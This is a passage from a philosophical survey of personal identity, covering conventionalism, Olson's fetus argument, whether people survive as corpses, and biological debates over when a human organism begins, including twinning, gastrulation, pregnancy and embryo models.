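"Convention" suggests a rule like driving on the left, which we need only because everyone has to do the same thing, and which we could change next year. David Lewis defined conventions in roughly this way, but conventionalists about persons mostly deny that the relevant practices are conventions in his sense. You can't stop dreading tomorrow's operation by deciding that the patient will be somebody else. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller point out that borders, too, might turn out to be the product of inborn territorial instincts that we share with other primates. Nations would still depend on how people behave, even if people could not behave otherwise. Some person-directed practices are easier to change than others. A legislature can change when heirs inherit, but it has much less control over what people fear.

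Attitudes sometimes change, however. Suppose that Ruth identifies with her body at forty and with her mind at seventy. Braddon-Mitchell and Caroline West hold that in that case there are two overlapping people, one for each set of attitudes, and that when Ruth said "I" at forty, the word was ambiguous between them. *Animal Interrupted* (2014) objects that conventionalists must either choose arbitrarily whose perspective counts or treat all perspectives equally. If they treat them equally, there may be no rational way to make a decision that would change the attitudes. The paper's example is Pascal's wager, in which someone sets out to acquire religious belief for the sake of a possible afterlife.

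Miller raises a harder case against her own side. In an imaginary society, people are beheaded at a certain age, and each expects to live on as a particular eagle-like creature. They look forward to the creature's experiences, and after the beheading everyone treats it as the person who was beheaded. You visit this society when you are nearly old enough to be beheaded, and learn of a herb that would give you the same attitudes. If attitudes are enough for survival, it seems you should take the herb.

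Miller could say that the locals survive and that you would not, because a herb that changed you so much would leave you with no reason to anticipate the life of whoever had swallowed it. But people with the right attitudes could then still never be wrong about their own survival, which she finds unacceptable. She prefers to add a requirement. Perhaps you can truly anticipate a creature's experiences only if you expect it to remember some of yours, or perhaps being the same person requires psychological continuity, whatever people's practices are. On either requirement, nobody survives as an eagle and the whole society is mistaken.

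An embryo at ten weeks has no mental life, and neither does a patient who has permanently lost consciousness. If being the same person requires psychological continuity, no community could make Ruth the same person as that embryo or that patient, however its members spoke, felt or behaved. That would rule out the conventions that identify her with the organism or the body, and convention could decide only how much of a mind she needs to persist.

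## Whether you were once a fetus and will one day be a corpse

Anyone who thinks that we persist through psychological continuity has to say that Ruth was never a ten-week-old fetus, because a fetus of that age has no mental life for hers to continue. Olson (1997) argues in *Was I Ever a Fetus?* that this is a good reason to reject the view. The animalist David Mackie later made a parallel argument about corpses. His argument is also a problem for most animalists, because they think that we never become corpses.

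### The fetus argument

Applied to Ruth, Olson's argument goes as follows:

1. If we persist through psychological continuity, then Ruth existed at an earlier time only if she is psychologically continuous with something that existed then.
2. A ten-week-old fetus has no mental states and no mental capacities.
3. Nobody can be psychologically continuous with a being that has no psychology.
4. So if we persist through psychological continuity, Ruth was never a ten-week-old fetus.
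5. But Ruth was once a ten-week-old fetus.
6. So we do not persist through psychological continuity.

The second premise is safe. Olson relies on the biologist Harold Morowitz and the physicist James Trefil, who wrote that the cortex starts to work between 25 and 32 weeks after fertilization. McMahan's dates are earlier, but even the earliest, 20 weeks, is late enough for the premise to hold. One could try to avoid the third premise by counting something very primitive, such as brainstem activity, as a kind of mental life. Olson replies that Ruth would then survive her stroke, since her brainstem still works, which defenders of psychological continuity don't want to say. This also wouldn't help with the early embryo, which has no nervous system.

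Olson thinks we learn the fifth premise both from our parents and from embryology. He also points out that people on all sides of the abortion debate usually call a fetus a potential person, meaning that it might later *be* a person. Most theories of personal identity imply that this never happens, but few of their defenders have said that the debate therefore rests on a mistake.

A defender of psychological continuity might say that "Ruth was once a fetus" is true only in the loose sense that a fetus developed into her. We say that Slovakia and the Czech Republic were once a single country, and nobody takes this to mean that two countries are identical to one. Olson answers with the example of a five-year-old who finds her baby brother disgusting. When her parents tell her that she was once a baby too, they mean that she herself nursed and cried at night. The claim that she once lived inside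 her mother seems to be of the same kind. The example is persuasive about what people mean, but it doesn't show that what they mean is true. A determined opponent can say that we are all wrong about our first few months.

Olson also compares the fetus with a patient in a vegetative state. Neither has a cerebrum that can support thought. The fetus will acquire one and the patient won't, but psychological continuity depends on links between mental states that somebody has or had, and neither the fetus nor the patient can provide those links. So anyone who denies on these grounds that Ruth is the patient after the stroke must also deny that she was the fetus, which many people would find much harder.

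Peter Unger held that once Ruth has become a person, she survives only as long as her basic mental capacities do, but that she could have existed earlier without any. Olson objected that the obvious way to complete this account leads to a contradiction. Suppose a fetus persists through biological continuity. It is then identical to any later organism that is biologically continuous with it, including the patient in the hospital bed. Since Ruth was the fetus, she is the patient, but under the rule for persons she can't be. Olson found a rule that avoids this contradiction, but it has three clauses, one for persons, one for the time before anyone is a person and one for the transition. He doubted that such an account was coherent. Someone who wants psychology to matter but also wants Ruth to have been a fetus would do better with the hybrid account, on which she survives the stroke and the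 conflict doesn't arise.

### What became of the fetus

Suppose the fifth premise is false and Ruth came into existence only when the fetus, or the baby, developed the right sort of mind. There was certainly a fetus in her mother's womb before that, and Olson asks what happened to it.

The fetus may have ceased to exist when Ruth appeared. In that case, a healthy human fetus always perishes because its brain has developed normally, while one whose brain is too damaged to support thought may live on. We can understand how losing the ability to think might end someone's existence, but it is very hard to see how gaining it could. Hershenov (2005), in *Do dead bodies pose a problem for biological approaches to personal identity?*, comments that biologists would be surprised to learn that fetuses perish this way.

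Alternatively, the fetus survived and grew into an adult organism but never became Ruth, who has shared its matter since she came into existence. This view faces the thinking-animal argument again, since the grown-up fetus has a healthy brain and ought to be thinking Ruth's thoughts. But if Baker's reply to that argument works, or Parfit and McMahan's does, it also answers the question about the fetus.

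Some philosophers hold that things have parts in time as well as in space. They can say that Ruth is the portion of the organism's history that has psychological continuity, so the early fetus belongs to the organism's history but not to hers. Olson replies that by the same reasoning no adult was ever a child, because the adult portion of a life is one thing and the childhood portion another. Defenders of the view then need a theory of language that makes it true that women were once girls, and such a theory might also make it true that they were once fetuses.

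### Being the same person and being the same thing

Baker replied to Olson in *What am I?* (1999). According to Francescotti (2005), in *Fetuses, Corpses and the Psychological Approach to Personal Identity*, her reply turns on the difference between two claims:

- Necessarily, whatever is a person has psychological features.
- Whatever is a person has psychological features necessarily.

The first claim is about what it takes to count as a person. It resembles the claim that a wife must be married, which is true even though a woman who is now a wife could have stayed single. The second claim follows from person essentialism, and only it implies that Ruth never existed as a mindless fetus. So a defender of psychological continuity can accept the first and reject the second. On this version, Ruth needs psychological continuity to remain the same *person*, but she may have existed before she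 was a person.

Baker doesn't need this solution, since she denies that she was ever a fetus. Francescotti recommends it and defends it against the charge that it makes identity relative. Some philosophers hold that a thing at one time can be the same animal as a thing at another time but a different person, and that there is no further question of whether they are simply identical. This conflicts with the principle that identical things share all their properties. Francescotti replies that we can say something is "not the same person" without denying identity. If a dancer loses the ability to dance, she is no longer the same dancer, because she is no longer a dancer, but she still exists.

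The reply shows that Olson's argument doesn't defeat every view that deserves to be called psychological, but only by giving up what most holders of such views believe, that Ruth would no longer exist if her mind were completely destroyed. Francescotti's version allows her to continue as a vegetative patient or a corpse, and he says himself that it is consistent with animalism. It also covers only the times at which someone is a person, which is the gap Olson and Witt found in the usual question about persons. "She isn't the same person" becomes rather like the remark of the friend who visits Ruth in her dementia, since it can be true of a woman who is still there. Someone who wants to know when Ruth began needs a different theory, and the fetus argument still counts against the view that she began when her mind did.

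### The argument from dead people

Mackie's argument replaces the fetus in Olson's with a corpse. Mackie argues that Ruth will one day be a dead body and that a dead body has no psychology, so psychological continuity is not necessary for her to exist. Because this argument has the same form as Olson's, Baker's distinction allows the same reply. The controversial premise is that Ruth will be a corpse rather than leave one behind.

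Fred Feldman gave the name "termination thesis" to the opposite view, that people "go out of existence when they die". On this view, Ruth ceases to exist when she dies, rather than merely ceasing to be a person. Feldman rejects the thesis partly because of how we think about other dead things. A student who dissects a frog assumes that this same frog once ate flies, and it would be odd to say that a dead tree in the garden had never been alive. Nor does anything seem to come into or go out of existence when a person dies. Hershenov answered that a great deal changes inside an organism when it dies, even if nobody at the bedside can see it.

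Among animalists, Mackie, Feldman, Ayers and W. R. Carter hold that an animal usually continues to exist as a corpse after it dies. Van Inwagen, Olson and Hershenov agree with Aristotle and Locke that it doesn't. It makes little practical difference which side is right. But if we continue as corpses, being alive is only a temporary feature of ours, like being a child.

Olson (2004), in *Animalism and the Corpse Problem*, supports the termination thesis by comparing an organism to a fountain. A fountain keeps its shape while water flows through it, and an organism keeps its form through the constant activity of its life. A corpse, like a marble statue, keeps its form because its materials happen to be fairly stable. When an organism's life activity stops for good, it is natural to say that the organism has gone, even though its solid parts take longer to disperse than a fountain's water does.

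Those who think an animal can survive as a corpse have to say what keeps it in existence after death. Ayers and Mackie suggest, roughly, that an animal persists as long as the arrangement of its particles is due to its life-sustaining activities when it was last alive. Olson objects that this is too permissive. Suppose that fire destroys all of Ruth's corpse except one finger. The arrangement of the finger's particles is due to her life, so the rule implies that she has survived as a finger. One could require that most of her parts remain, but a living organism can lose any number of parts if its vital organs still work, so the number of parts seems irrelevant. One could instead require that the remains be an organism. But if an organism can be lifeless, we then need to know which lifeless things were once living organisms, which the rule was supposed to tell us.

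Joseph LaPorte proposed that an organism persists while its life continues, and after that for as long as it keeps most of the structure it had at the last moment of its life. This rule excludes the finger. Hershenov, in *Organisms and their Bodies*, objects that we would never decide whether a teenager had survived by checking how much of her structure as a newborn was left. LaPorte's defenders could say that a living child changes her structure by growing, whereas a corpse only loses what it had. Hershenov replies that corpses also produce gases and blood clots, though this is hardly growth. His stronger objection compares a corpse with a frozen embryo. The embryo needs only warmth to start living again, so it makes sense to say that it still has the structure of an organism. But blood, heat or an electric shock will no more revive a corpse than a skeleton. Hershenov thinks the structure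 a corpse keeps is only a rough physical resemblance to the living body.

### The corpse problem

If Ruth no longer exists after she dies, we need to say what is lying on the bed. Markosian lists three possibilities, and finds all of them unappealing:

- A corpse is on the bed, and it is a new object that came into existence when she died.
- There is no corpse, because the particles that used to make her up no longer make up anything.
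- A corpse is on the bed, and it was there before she died, in the same place as Ruth but distinct from her.

Baker and Sydney Shoemaker argued that animalists must accept the third. Dying does not create a new object, so the object on the bed must have existed earlier, as a living body. Before Ruth's last illness that body had a working brain, and nothing could have stopped it from thinking what she thought. If she was an animal, and animals end at death, then the body was something else. There were therefore two thinkers, and Ruth could not have known whether she was the animal or the body. Animalists use the same reasoning against everyone else, so if it is good, it seems to refute them too.

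Olson replies that the problem depends on assuming that a human body can continue to exist after death but a human animal cannot, and that these two assumptions don't fit together. If a body can outlast death, there is no obvious reason why an animal can't. The body would then be the animal, and only one thing would be thinking. But if corpses are too unlike living things for an animal to become one, a living body can't become one either. The corpse would then be a new thing that could not have been thinking before death. Olson favours the view that the corpse is new, though he regards the question as open.

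Animalism's opponents can't use either solution. To use the first, they would have to say that the person is the animal, which they deny. To use the second, they would have to say that the fetus perished and a different organism replaced it when thought began. Olson finds this absurd because the same life continues before and after the first thought, whereas no life continues in the corpse. But his reply doesn't apply to Baker's own position, because she thinks that the fetus survives and that the person is something additional.

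Hershenov accepts the second possibility on Markosian's list and denies that there are any corpses. His reason is that nothing seems to hold one together in a principled way:

- A liquid belongs to a living body if the body's life processes have taken it up, but it may belong to a corpse just because it has pooled in a cavity.
- A leg that has died while its owner is still alive is no longer part of her, on Hershenov's view, but everyone would count it as part of her corpse.
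- If a pathologist removes an organ and sews it back in, we say that it is part of the corpse again, although nothing has assimilated it.

Hershenov infers that a corpse could not be the earlier organism, and also that corpses do not exist. Van Inwagen and Merricks agree that there are only particles in the shape of a corpse. This is hard to accept for someone who believes in tables and statues, since most of those are no better unified than a corpse, but someone who already denies that tables exist gives up nothing more. *Bodily Thought and the Corpse Problem* (Árnadóttir 2013) offers animalists another response, which is to deny that bodies think. They then have to explain why Baker or Shoemaker can't likewise deny that animals think.

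Olson's answer gets rid of the extra thinker. It still has the odd consequence that something with Ruth's face and weight, wearing her wedding ring, is only a few minutes old. People who find that incredible have a reason to side with Mackie, though it is unrelated to how many thinkers were present before she died.

### Bringing back the dead

In *Surviving death*, Francescotti (2018) tries to show that animals outlast their deaths, without relying on how we talk about them. He uses a story by Steven Luper, who accepts the termination thesis. A man dies of a heart attack, and his nephew freezes the corpse after it has started to decompose. Centuries later, scientists thaw it, move every atom back to where it was before the heart attack, and restore his life.

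Most of us would say this is the same man. Francescotti asks what makes him the same. An unbroken path through space connects the man who died to the man who revived. Each state of the body helped to cause the next, its parts changed only gradually, it was a human body throughout, and nothing else is an equally good candidate to be him. But all of these facts also connect the man who died to the corpse. If these facts are enough to make the revived man identical to him, then the corpse was identical to him too, both in the freezer and in the hours before the nephew arrived.

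Suppose a second man dies in the same way but has no nephew. His body decomposes for the same number of hours and then keeps decomposing. Whether something exists at one time can't depend on what happens later, so the second man must also have existed during those first hours. The same is true of most people who have died in bed, since they are no different from him.

Van Inwagen could reject the argument's first step, because he thinks that a life disrupted by decay can never resume. On his view, the scientists have made a new man who resembles the old one. Alternatively, the man may have stopped existing and then existed again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a machine that takes someone apart, stores the atoms in stacks and later puts them back together. If that person could return at all, they would not have existed while their atoms were in stacks, and a believer in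 the termination thesis can say the same about the man's time in the freezer. Francescotti answers that nothing relevant was missing in the freezer. His opponents think that a life was missing, or at least the capacity for one. He points out that frozen embryos survive without any vital activity, but they still have the capacity for it, and the corpse had lost it. The argument therefore won't convince anyone who isn't already inclined to think that an organism can exist without that capacity.

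### Decay as an end

If Mackie and Feldman are right, Ruth ends at some stage of decay, but no stage is an obvious endpoint. Bacteria fill the body with gas, insects arrive, and some of the fat may turn into a waxy substance that slows decay. The soft tissue disappears long before the bones. Mackie says that an organism lasts while the organization of its parts "remains sufficiently nearly intact", a condition that could cover a wide range of these stages.

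The date on which Ruth ceases to exist would also depend heavily on what her family does with her body. She would cease to exist the day they had her cremated, but she might last for decades if they had her embalmed. It seems to follow that some Egyptians who died more than three thousand years ago still exist as mummies in museums. Mackie could accept this, since he doesn't claim that existing as a corpse has any value for the person.

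On this view, Ruth can cease to exist gradually. She definitely exists an hour after her death and definitely doesn't exist when only ashes are left, but there may be a long period in between when it isn't correct to say either that she exists or that she doesn't. The termination thesis doesn't give an exact moment either, though the unclear period is much shorter. Olson admits that organisms usually die gradually, that hypothermia can make it especially hard to say whether someone is alive, and that in some cases there may be no fact about whether we have a living thing or a corpse.

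Vagueness alone is therefore a poor reason for saying that a person ends at death rather than through decay. A better reason is that something stops at death, so we know what has ended even if we can't say precisely when, whereas in decay a resemblance slowly fades. We could get a date by ruling that Ruth ceases to exist when she has lost half her structure, but nothing about Ruth makes half a better choice than a third.

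### "She is buried there"

Ruth's daughter might point to a grave and say, "She is buried there, next to my father." Taken literally, this implies that Ruth still exists and is underground. Headstones begin "Here lies", and Judith Jarvis Thomson observed that after a roof falls in, we may say there are dead people in the house. Feldman cites such expressions but admits that they don't settle the matter, because we can talk about dead bodies instead without losing anything we wanted to say. Other expressions, such as those in Sider's example of the mourners, suggest the opposite.

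The daughter's remark is also suspect because she could say the same thing after fifty years, when the coffin holds little but bones, or if the grave had only ever held an urn of ashes. Nobody who thinks we persist as corpses believes Ruth is a quantity of ash. "Ruth is dead" is no better as evidence, because it means roughly that she died earlier. "Socrates is dead" is true even though nothing is left of Socrates.

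Olson takes "I was once a fetus" literally and uses it as evidence, but he disagrees with ordinary language about corpses, which he accepts is on his opponents' side. This creates a difficulty for him, because if "Here lies Ruth" can mean that her remains lie here, then "Ruth was once a fetus" could mean that she grew from one. He can reply that a single life connects Ruth with the fetus and no life connects her with the corpse. That gives an animalist a good reason to treat the two sayings differently, but it gives no reason to someone who isn't yet an animalist, so the fetus argument depends on animalism more than it first appears.

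American law, like the mourners, is ambivalent about the dead. Leshem (2024), in *Dead Bodies as Quasi-Persons*, argues from a broad history of state, territorial and federal law that it places dead bodies between things and persons, with some but not all of the moral interests we associate with persons. Such treatment would make sense if Ruth were still there in a diminished condition, but it would make equal sense if she were gone and people thought they owed something to what she had left behind. Practices like these matter more on Schechtman's theory, which *Are there dead persons?* extends to the dead. If that theory is right, the daughter's visits to the grave are relevant to whether her mother is in it, whereas on a realist view they show only how much she misses her.

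## Whether biology shows when a human organism begins

If Ruth was once a fetus, she was presumably also something younger. Embryologists can describe almost every step between a fertilized egg and a newborn baby, but this has not settled how far back she goes. Biologists and philosophers of biology still disagree about what an organism is, and several of these steps could count as the start of one.

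### From one cell to a newborn

The table counts time from fertilization. Doctors usually count from the mother's last period, which adds about two weeks. The early times come from the *Glossary* (2025) that the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) issues with its guidelines. Most of the later ones come from Smith and Brogaard's *Sixteen Days* (2003).

| Stage | Time | What changes | How abruptly |
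|---|---|---|---|
| Fertilization | First day or so | A sperm and an egg become one cell | Over about a day |
| First divisions | To about day 4 | One cell becomes 16, without overall growth | In steps 18 to 24 hours apart |
| Blastocyst | Days 5 to 6 | An outer layer separates from an inner cluster | Gradually |
| Implantation | About days 6 to 13 | The embryo burrows into the lining of the womb | Over about a week |
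| Gastrulation | About days 14 to 16 | Layers and a body axis form, and natural twinning ends | Over two or three days |
| Early brain | From the third week | A neural tube forms, then a brainstem from about day 40 | Gradually |
| Viability | About 20 weeks | The fetus could survive outside the womb | No particular change in the fetus |
| Birth | About day 266 | The baby breathes and leaves the placenta behind | Over minutes or hours |

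Fertilization takes time because it happens in several steps. The membranes of the two cells fuse, and the nucleus of the sperm passes into the egg. The two nuclei then meet and shed their own membranes before their two sets of 23 chromosomes come together. The result is a zygote, a single large cell inside a thin shell called the zona pellucida.

The zygote divides inside this shell, and the cells get smaller with each division. Up to the eight-cell stage, any one of them could develop into a complete human being if separated from the rest. By the blastocyst stage, the cells have different roles. The outer layer attaches the embryo to the womb and helps form the placenta, while the inner cluster forms the embryo proper. During gastrulation, cells migrate and fold into three layers. One will form the skin and nervous system, another the muscles, blood and skeleton, and the third the lungs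 and the lining of the gut.

The brain has no equally distinct starting point. Smith and Brogaard say sentience begins at about 20 weeks, the early end of McMahan's range. They deny that a human being begins then, or when the brainstem forms, because in both cases one part of an existing organism has become more complex. Someone who thinks Ruth is a mind could agree, since on that view the organism existed before she did.

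### The case for fertilization

Grisez argues in *When Do People Begin?* that most of us began when a sperm and an egg fused. Fusion turned two cells, each with its own membrane, into one new living thing that went on to develop continuously. Grisez adds the principle that something already belongs to a kind if it will become a clear example of that kind while remaining the same individual. A zygote will grow into an adult human being, so by this principle it is already a human being.

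Anyone who disagrees has to find a later point at which one individual ceased to exist and another replaced it. Grisez thinks such replacements are usually easy to recognize, as when an animal dies or digests its food, and that nothing so clear happens as an embryo grows. The Jesuit philosopher Joseph Donceel proposed the early development of the brain and sense organs as that point. Grisez replies that the first brain tissue can't think either and is only a precursor of a brain that can. He adds that the zygote already contains earlier precursors.

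People often argue that a human organism begins at fertilization because a new genome forms then. Grisez rejects this argument because identical twins are two people with the same genome, and living tissue from a dead person still has that person's genome. Sometimes fertilization goes wrong and produces a hydatidiform mole, a growth that is genetically human and unique but develops only into placental tissue. Grisez concludes that a fertilized egg is a person only if it contains the beginnings of a body that could support at least some thought. On this view, many early pregnancy losses are not deaths of human beings, because the egg never had what it needed to become one.

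The weak point is the phrase "while remaining the same individual". The Catholic philosopher Norman Ford accepted that a zygote is a living human individual but denied that it is the *same* individual as the later baby. Grisez's observation that most biologists date a new individual's life from fertilization doesn't help much, because a biologist can say that without having considered whether the one-celled individual survives its first division.

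### The twinning argument

Suppose that the embryo in Ruth's mother had split in two on day 8, and that Ruth had grown up with an identical twin, Clara. We can then ask which of them the embryo was before it split:

1. Ruth and Clara are two people, so Ruth is not Clara.
2. If the embryo had been identical to Ruth and also to Clara, Ruth would have been Clara.
3. So the embryo was not identical to both of them.
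4. If it split evenly, nothing made it one of them rather than the other.
5. So it was neither of them.

Parfit applied this reasoning to a divided cerebrum. It shows that twins from an even split begin when the split happens, but it doesn't rule out an earlier organism that ceased to exist on day 8.

Damschen, Gómez-Lobo and Schönecker (2006), in *Sixteen Days?*, work through three ways in which twinning might happen:

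- In budding, a cell or a few cells break away from an embryo and start again on their own. The original embryo is then one of the twins, and the other twin is a few days younger.
- In separation, two embryos have been lying side by side since the first division and later move apart. Both twins existed before they separated. The paper finds this the least plausible of the three.
- In fission, one embryo splits more or less evenly. It ceases to exist, and two new ones begin.

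Ford objected that if an embryo ceases to exist when it splits into twins, a human being vanishes without dying, and the twins are their parents' grandchildren. Grisez accepted that this conflicts with common sense, but replied that common sense is a poor guide to things as unfamiliar as early embryos. An amoeba also ceases to exist when it divides, yet nobody doubts that it existed beforehand.

Damschen and colleagues put the natural rate of identical twinning at no more than 0.25 per cent. To show that Ruth, who had no twin, was never an early embryo, the argument from twinning has to rely on the fact that her embryo *could* have split. But a stick that you could break in two is one stick until you break it. Ruth is likewise one person at forty, even though surgeons could in principle divide her cerebrum.

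Ford thought that the embryo's case was different because its capacity to become two comes from within. Grisez answers that if every zygote had an active tendency to produce twins, every zygote would do so unless something prevented it. In his view, early embryos can at most *undergo* division. I don't think he needs this reply, because some flatworms divide without outside help, and each is a single flatworm until it does.

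The reverse also happens. Two early embryos can merge and grow into one person, whose body then contains two genetically different lines of cells. Such people are rare, as ISSCR notes. Again, at least one of the original embryos must have ceased to exist or become part of the other, but that doesn't show that there were never two.

### The argument for day 16

Twinning is only part of Smith and Brogaard's argument. They begin with what makes something a *substance*, a single thing that remains itself while its features change, and list twelve conditions for being a human individual.

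Six of the conditions apply to any substance, such as a planet or a football. A substance takes up space, has a complete outer boundary and has no gaps between its parts. It can change, but it cannot become a different substance. It also doesn't depend on one particular other thing, the way a smile depends on a face. Four more conditions apply to living systems. A living system needs a protective covering and internal processes that stay within certain limits. It must also be able to restore order after a disturbance and repair its covering. The eleventh condition is that a human individual cannot divide naturally into two things that meet the first ten. The last is that it cannot be just a part of a larger individual, which excludes things like Ruth's heart that meet the other conditions.

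The zygote meets the first ten conditions, but Smith and Brogaard think it ceases to exist at its first division, as an amoeba does. After that there are several cells stuck together inside a shell, each dividing independently. The cells begin to exchange signals at about the 16-cell stage, but neither the cluster nor the blastocyst has a way of restoring order as a whole.

Gastrulation is supposed to change this. The embryo acquires a head end and a tail end, and a boundary forms between it and the tissues that will become its membranes. Its cells now have different functions depending on their position. It can no longer become two embryos, because neither half could repeat the folding. Splits just before this stage tend to produce conjoined twins, which Smith and Brogaard take as a sign that a real threshold is near and not just a definition they chose.

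They also say that the change is almost instantaneous, like two drops of water merging. This is hard to accept, because their own timetable spreads gastrulation over days 14 to 16. Gastrulation also involves a mass migration of cells, and nothing in their description of it corresponds to the moment when the drops touch.

In their reply, Damschen and colleagues accept the first ten conditions for the sake of argument and claim that the embryo meets them from the start.

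They deny that the zygote divides as an amoeba does. When an amoeba splits, each half gets its own outer boundary, but the zygote's cells stay inside the zona pellucida, a shell that they treat as the embryo's covering. This is doubtful, because the embryo hatches from the shell around day 6 or 7, and a shell can surround more than one thing, as a hen's egg with two yolks shows.

They also argue that the cells work together. Research on mice had suggested that the point where the sperm enters the egg affects which cells form the outer layer and which form the inner cluster. If so, the cells coordinate to some extent from the first day. Smith and Brogaard knew of this research and wrote in a note that the human individual might begin earlier than day 16. But the evidence was recent and came from mice, so it is a weak basis for dating the start of a human organism. The exchange of signals at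 the 16-cell stage is better evidence of coordination, though it happens a few days later.

The last part concerns repair. Doctors can remove a cell from an early embryo for genetic testing, apparently without harming it. Damschen and colleagues infer that the embryo can restore itself after a disturbance. An opponent could instead infer that the cells don't depend much on one another. People can therefore agree about what happens to the embryo and still disagree about whether it counts as self-repair.

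The remaining condition is that a human individual cannot divide. Damschen and colleagues object that this begs the question, because it turns a feature that embryos acquire at about two weeks into a requirement for existing at all. Very young organisms may be more flexible than older ones. Smith and Brogaard partly concede the point, allowing that a human being might exist before gastrulation if we are willing to say that human beings, like amoebas and flatworms, can have the potential to divide. I see no reason not to say this about very young human beings.

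### Whether a fetus is part of its mother

Smith and Brogaard have to show that a fetus is not part of its mother in the way that Ruth's heart is part of Ruth. They argue that it is like a tenant in a niche, a space that something fits into and can leave. They compare it to a pot of yoghurt, which is inside a refrigerator without being part of it, because the fetus floats in a fluid-filled cavity and has its own outer surface. On their account, birth only changes the fetus's surroundings, as leaving a spaceship changes an astronaut's.

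Kingma (2018), in *Nine Months*, grants their conditions and objects that a fetus doesn't meet them, because it is attached. She looks for its outer boundary in three places:

- If the fetus is only the future baby, the boundary must cut across the umbilical cord, where the tissue is continuous and blood is flowing. The fetus does hang in fluid, but so do several of our organs, which are joined to the rest of us by a stalk.
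- If the fetus includes the placenta, there is no surface on the mother's side. Cells from the embryo line her arteries, her blood fills spaces that those cells have made, and some of the placenta's branches grow straight into her tissue. When the placenta comes away after birth, it leaves a wound that normally bleeds by up to half a litre.
- If the fetus is everything inside the outermost membrane, the boundary still has to pass through the placenta, so the same difficulty returns.

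Kingma concludes that the fetus is part of the pregnant organism until birth. Smith and Brogaard hold that an attached part of a substance is not itself a substance. Combined with Kingma's conclusion, their standard implies that a human organism begins when it separates from its mother, nine months after conception.

This has the strange result that a baby born at 22 weeks would be an organism, while a much larger and healthier fetus a week past its due date would not. Kingma doesn't expect many people to accept this, and says they can avoid it by changing the conditions. Smith and Brogaard already have some room to do so. They offer their conditions as sufficient for being a human being, not necessary, and they count conjoined twins as two human beings although neither has a complete boundary of its own. They could also count a fetus and its mother as two. But then a complete boundary would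 no longer be a reason for choosing day 16 over an earlier date.

Kingma's claim about pregnancy doesn't depend on their conditions. In *Were You a Part of Your Mother?*, she applies four tests that biologists and philosophers of biology use to decide what belongs to an organism:

- The organism keeps its internal environment stable, and the fetus is inside that environment.
- The parts of an organism work together for survival and reproduction, and the mother's body adjusts itself to sustain the pregnancy.
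- An organism is physically continuous, and no gap separates the fetus from the mother.
- The immune system tolerates the organism's own parts, and it normally tolerates the fetus.

A tapeworm might pass some of these tests, but the host's body doesn't work to keep it there. Having different DNA doesn't stop the fetus from being part of the mother, since a transplanted kidney also has different DNA and still becomes part of the patient. Hershenov (2018) agrees that the usual arguments against counting the fetus as part of the mother are weak, including the one that compares it to a tenant.

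Other philosophers think the biology is less one-sided. Geddes (2022), in *Pregnancy, Parthood and Proper Overlap*, objects that Kingma overlooks the possibility that the fetus and mother share some parts, such as the placenta, without either being part of the other. *Mereology of pregnancy* (2022) also favours overlap, and argues that immune tolerance cannot be a test of parthood, because tolerance can be mutual, but the mother cannot be part of the fetus if the fetus is part of her. Grose (2018), in *Evolutionary Versus Physiological Individuals*, finds that the mother and fetus are two individuals on an evolutionary approach but one on a physiological approach.

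Even if Kingma is right, Ruth could have existed before birth. Kingma points out that a part of an organism can also be an organism, unless we add a principle that rules this out. Van Inwagen, for instance, thinks that the cells in our bodies are organisms. On such a view, Ruth was an organism inside another organism, and birth ended that arrangement without bringing her into existence. Birth is still the most dramatic change since fertilization. The baby soon supplies her own oxygen, relies on her own kidneys and begins to control her own temperature. Animalists who think that one organism can never be part of another should take birth seriously as a possible starting point. Kingma notes that neither Olson nor Snowdon discusses the question in his book on animalism.

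### Viability

Viability is a much weaker candidate for the start of a human organism. Smith and Brogaard compare becoming viable to ceasing to be the tallest player on a team, which can happen to a player who hasn't changed, if someone taller joins. Similarly, a fetus can become viable because a hospital has bought better equipment.

The survival figures show how much depends on other people. Edward Bell and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2022 on very premature babies born in a network of American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. They counted weeks in the doctors' way, from the last period:

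| Week of birth | Babies | Survived to leave hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | All live births | 11% |
| 22 | Those who received active treatment | 30% |
| 23 | Those who received active treatment | 56% |
| 28 | All live births | 94% |

Of 549 babies born alive at 22 weeks, doctors actively treated 200. Sixty of those survived, and none of the untreated babies did. Whether a fetus of that age is viable therefore depends partly on whether local doctors would try to save it. If viability marked the beginning of an organism, a pregnant woman could bring one into existence by moving to a city with a better hospital, and end its existence by going home. An artificial womb that worked from the first weeks would make almost every embryo viable without changing what an embryo is.

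Viability may still matter for other reasons, such as whether doctors can end a pregnancy without ending the fetus's life. That question is about what people may do, and it arises no matter when the organism began.

### Embryos and embryo models

The word "embryo" doesn't have a settled starting point either. The ISSCR uses it for everything that develops from the first division of the fertilized egg to about nine weeks, including the placenta and membranes. In classical embryology it often referred only to stages after implantation. A 1988 medical dictionary applies it from about two weeks, and a general dictionary from implantation. So people who disagree about when an embryo begins may only be using different definitions.

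Scientists can now also make structures that resemble embryos without fertilizing an egg. They grow stem cells together in three dimensions, and the cells organize themselves and reproduce key stages of development. ISSCR calls these structures stem cell-based embryo models. From 2021 its guidelines divided them into two classes. "Integrated" models contained both the embryonic tissues and the supporting ones, so they might realistically have developed further as a whole. "Non-integrated" models lacked some of these tissues, and the guidelines required less oversight for them.

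ISSCR dropped this division in 2025. New experiments had made it harder to defend, according to BioNews' *Event Review ISSCR Embryo Models Working Group Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (2025). BioNews' *Complexity without ethics* reports that a British code of practice had already criticized the division because some models in the supposedly simpler class had grown complex and advanced structures. ISSCR's working group recommended that all research on three-dimensional models have appropriate review, a clear scientific purpose and a defined time limit. BioNews' *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models, bans ectogenesis* explains that the new guidelines also forbid scientists to use human models for ectogenesis, the growth of a fetus outside a body.

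Because of these models, anyone defining "embryo" has to choose between defining it by where it came from and by what it can do. If an embryo is what develops from a fertilized egg, no model will ever be one, even if it could grow into a baby. But ISSCR doesn't apply this definition strictly. It also uses "embryo" for what develops when scientists put the nucleus of another cell into an emptied egg, or stimulate an unfertilized egg to divide. If an embryo is instead whatever can develop as embryos do, a model that can do so would be one, and scientists would have to find out which models can.

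Grisez's view fits the second kind of definition surprisingly well. He thinks fertilization matters because it normally produces something with the beginnings of a human body. On his principles, an embryo model with those same beginnings would apparently be a human being, even though it formed without a sperm or egg. Fertilization would then be the usual but not the only possible way for a human organism to begin.

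### What biology leaves open

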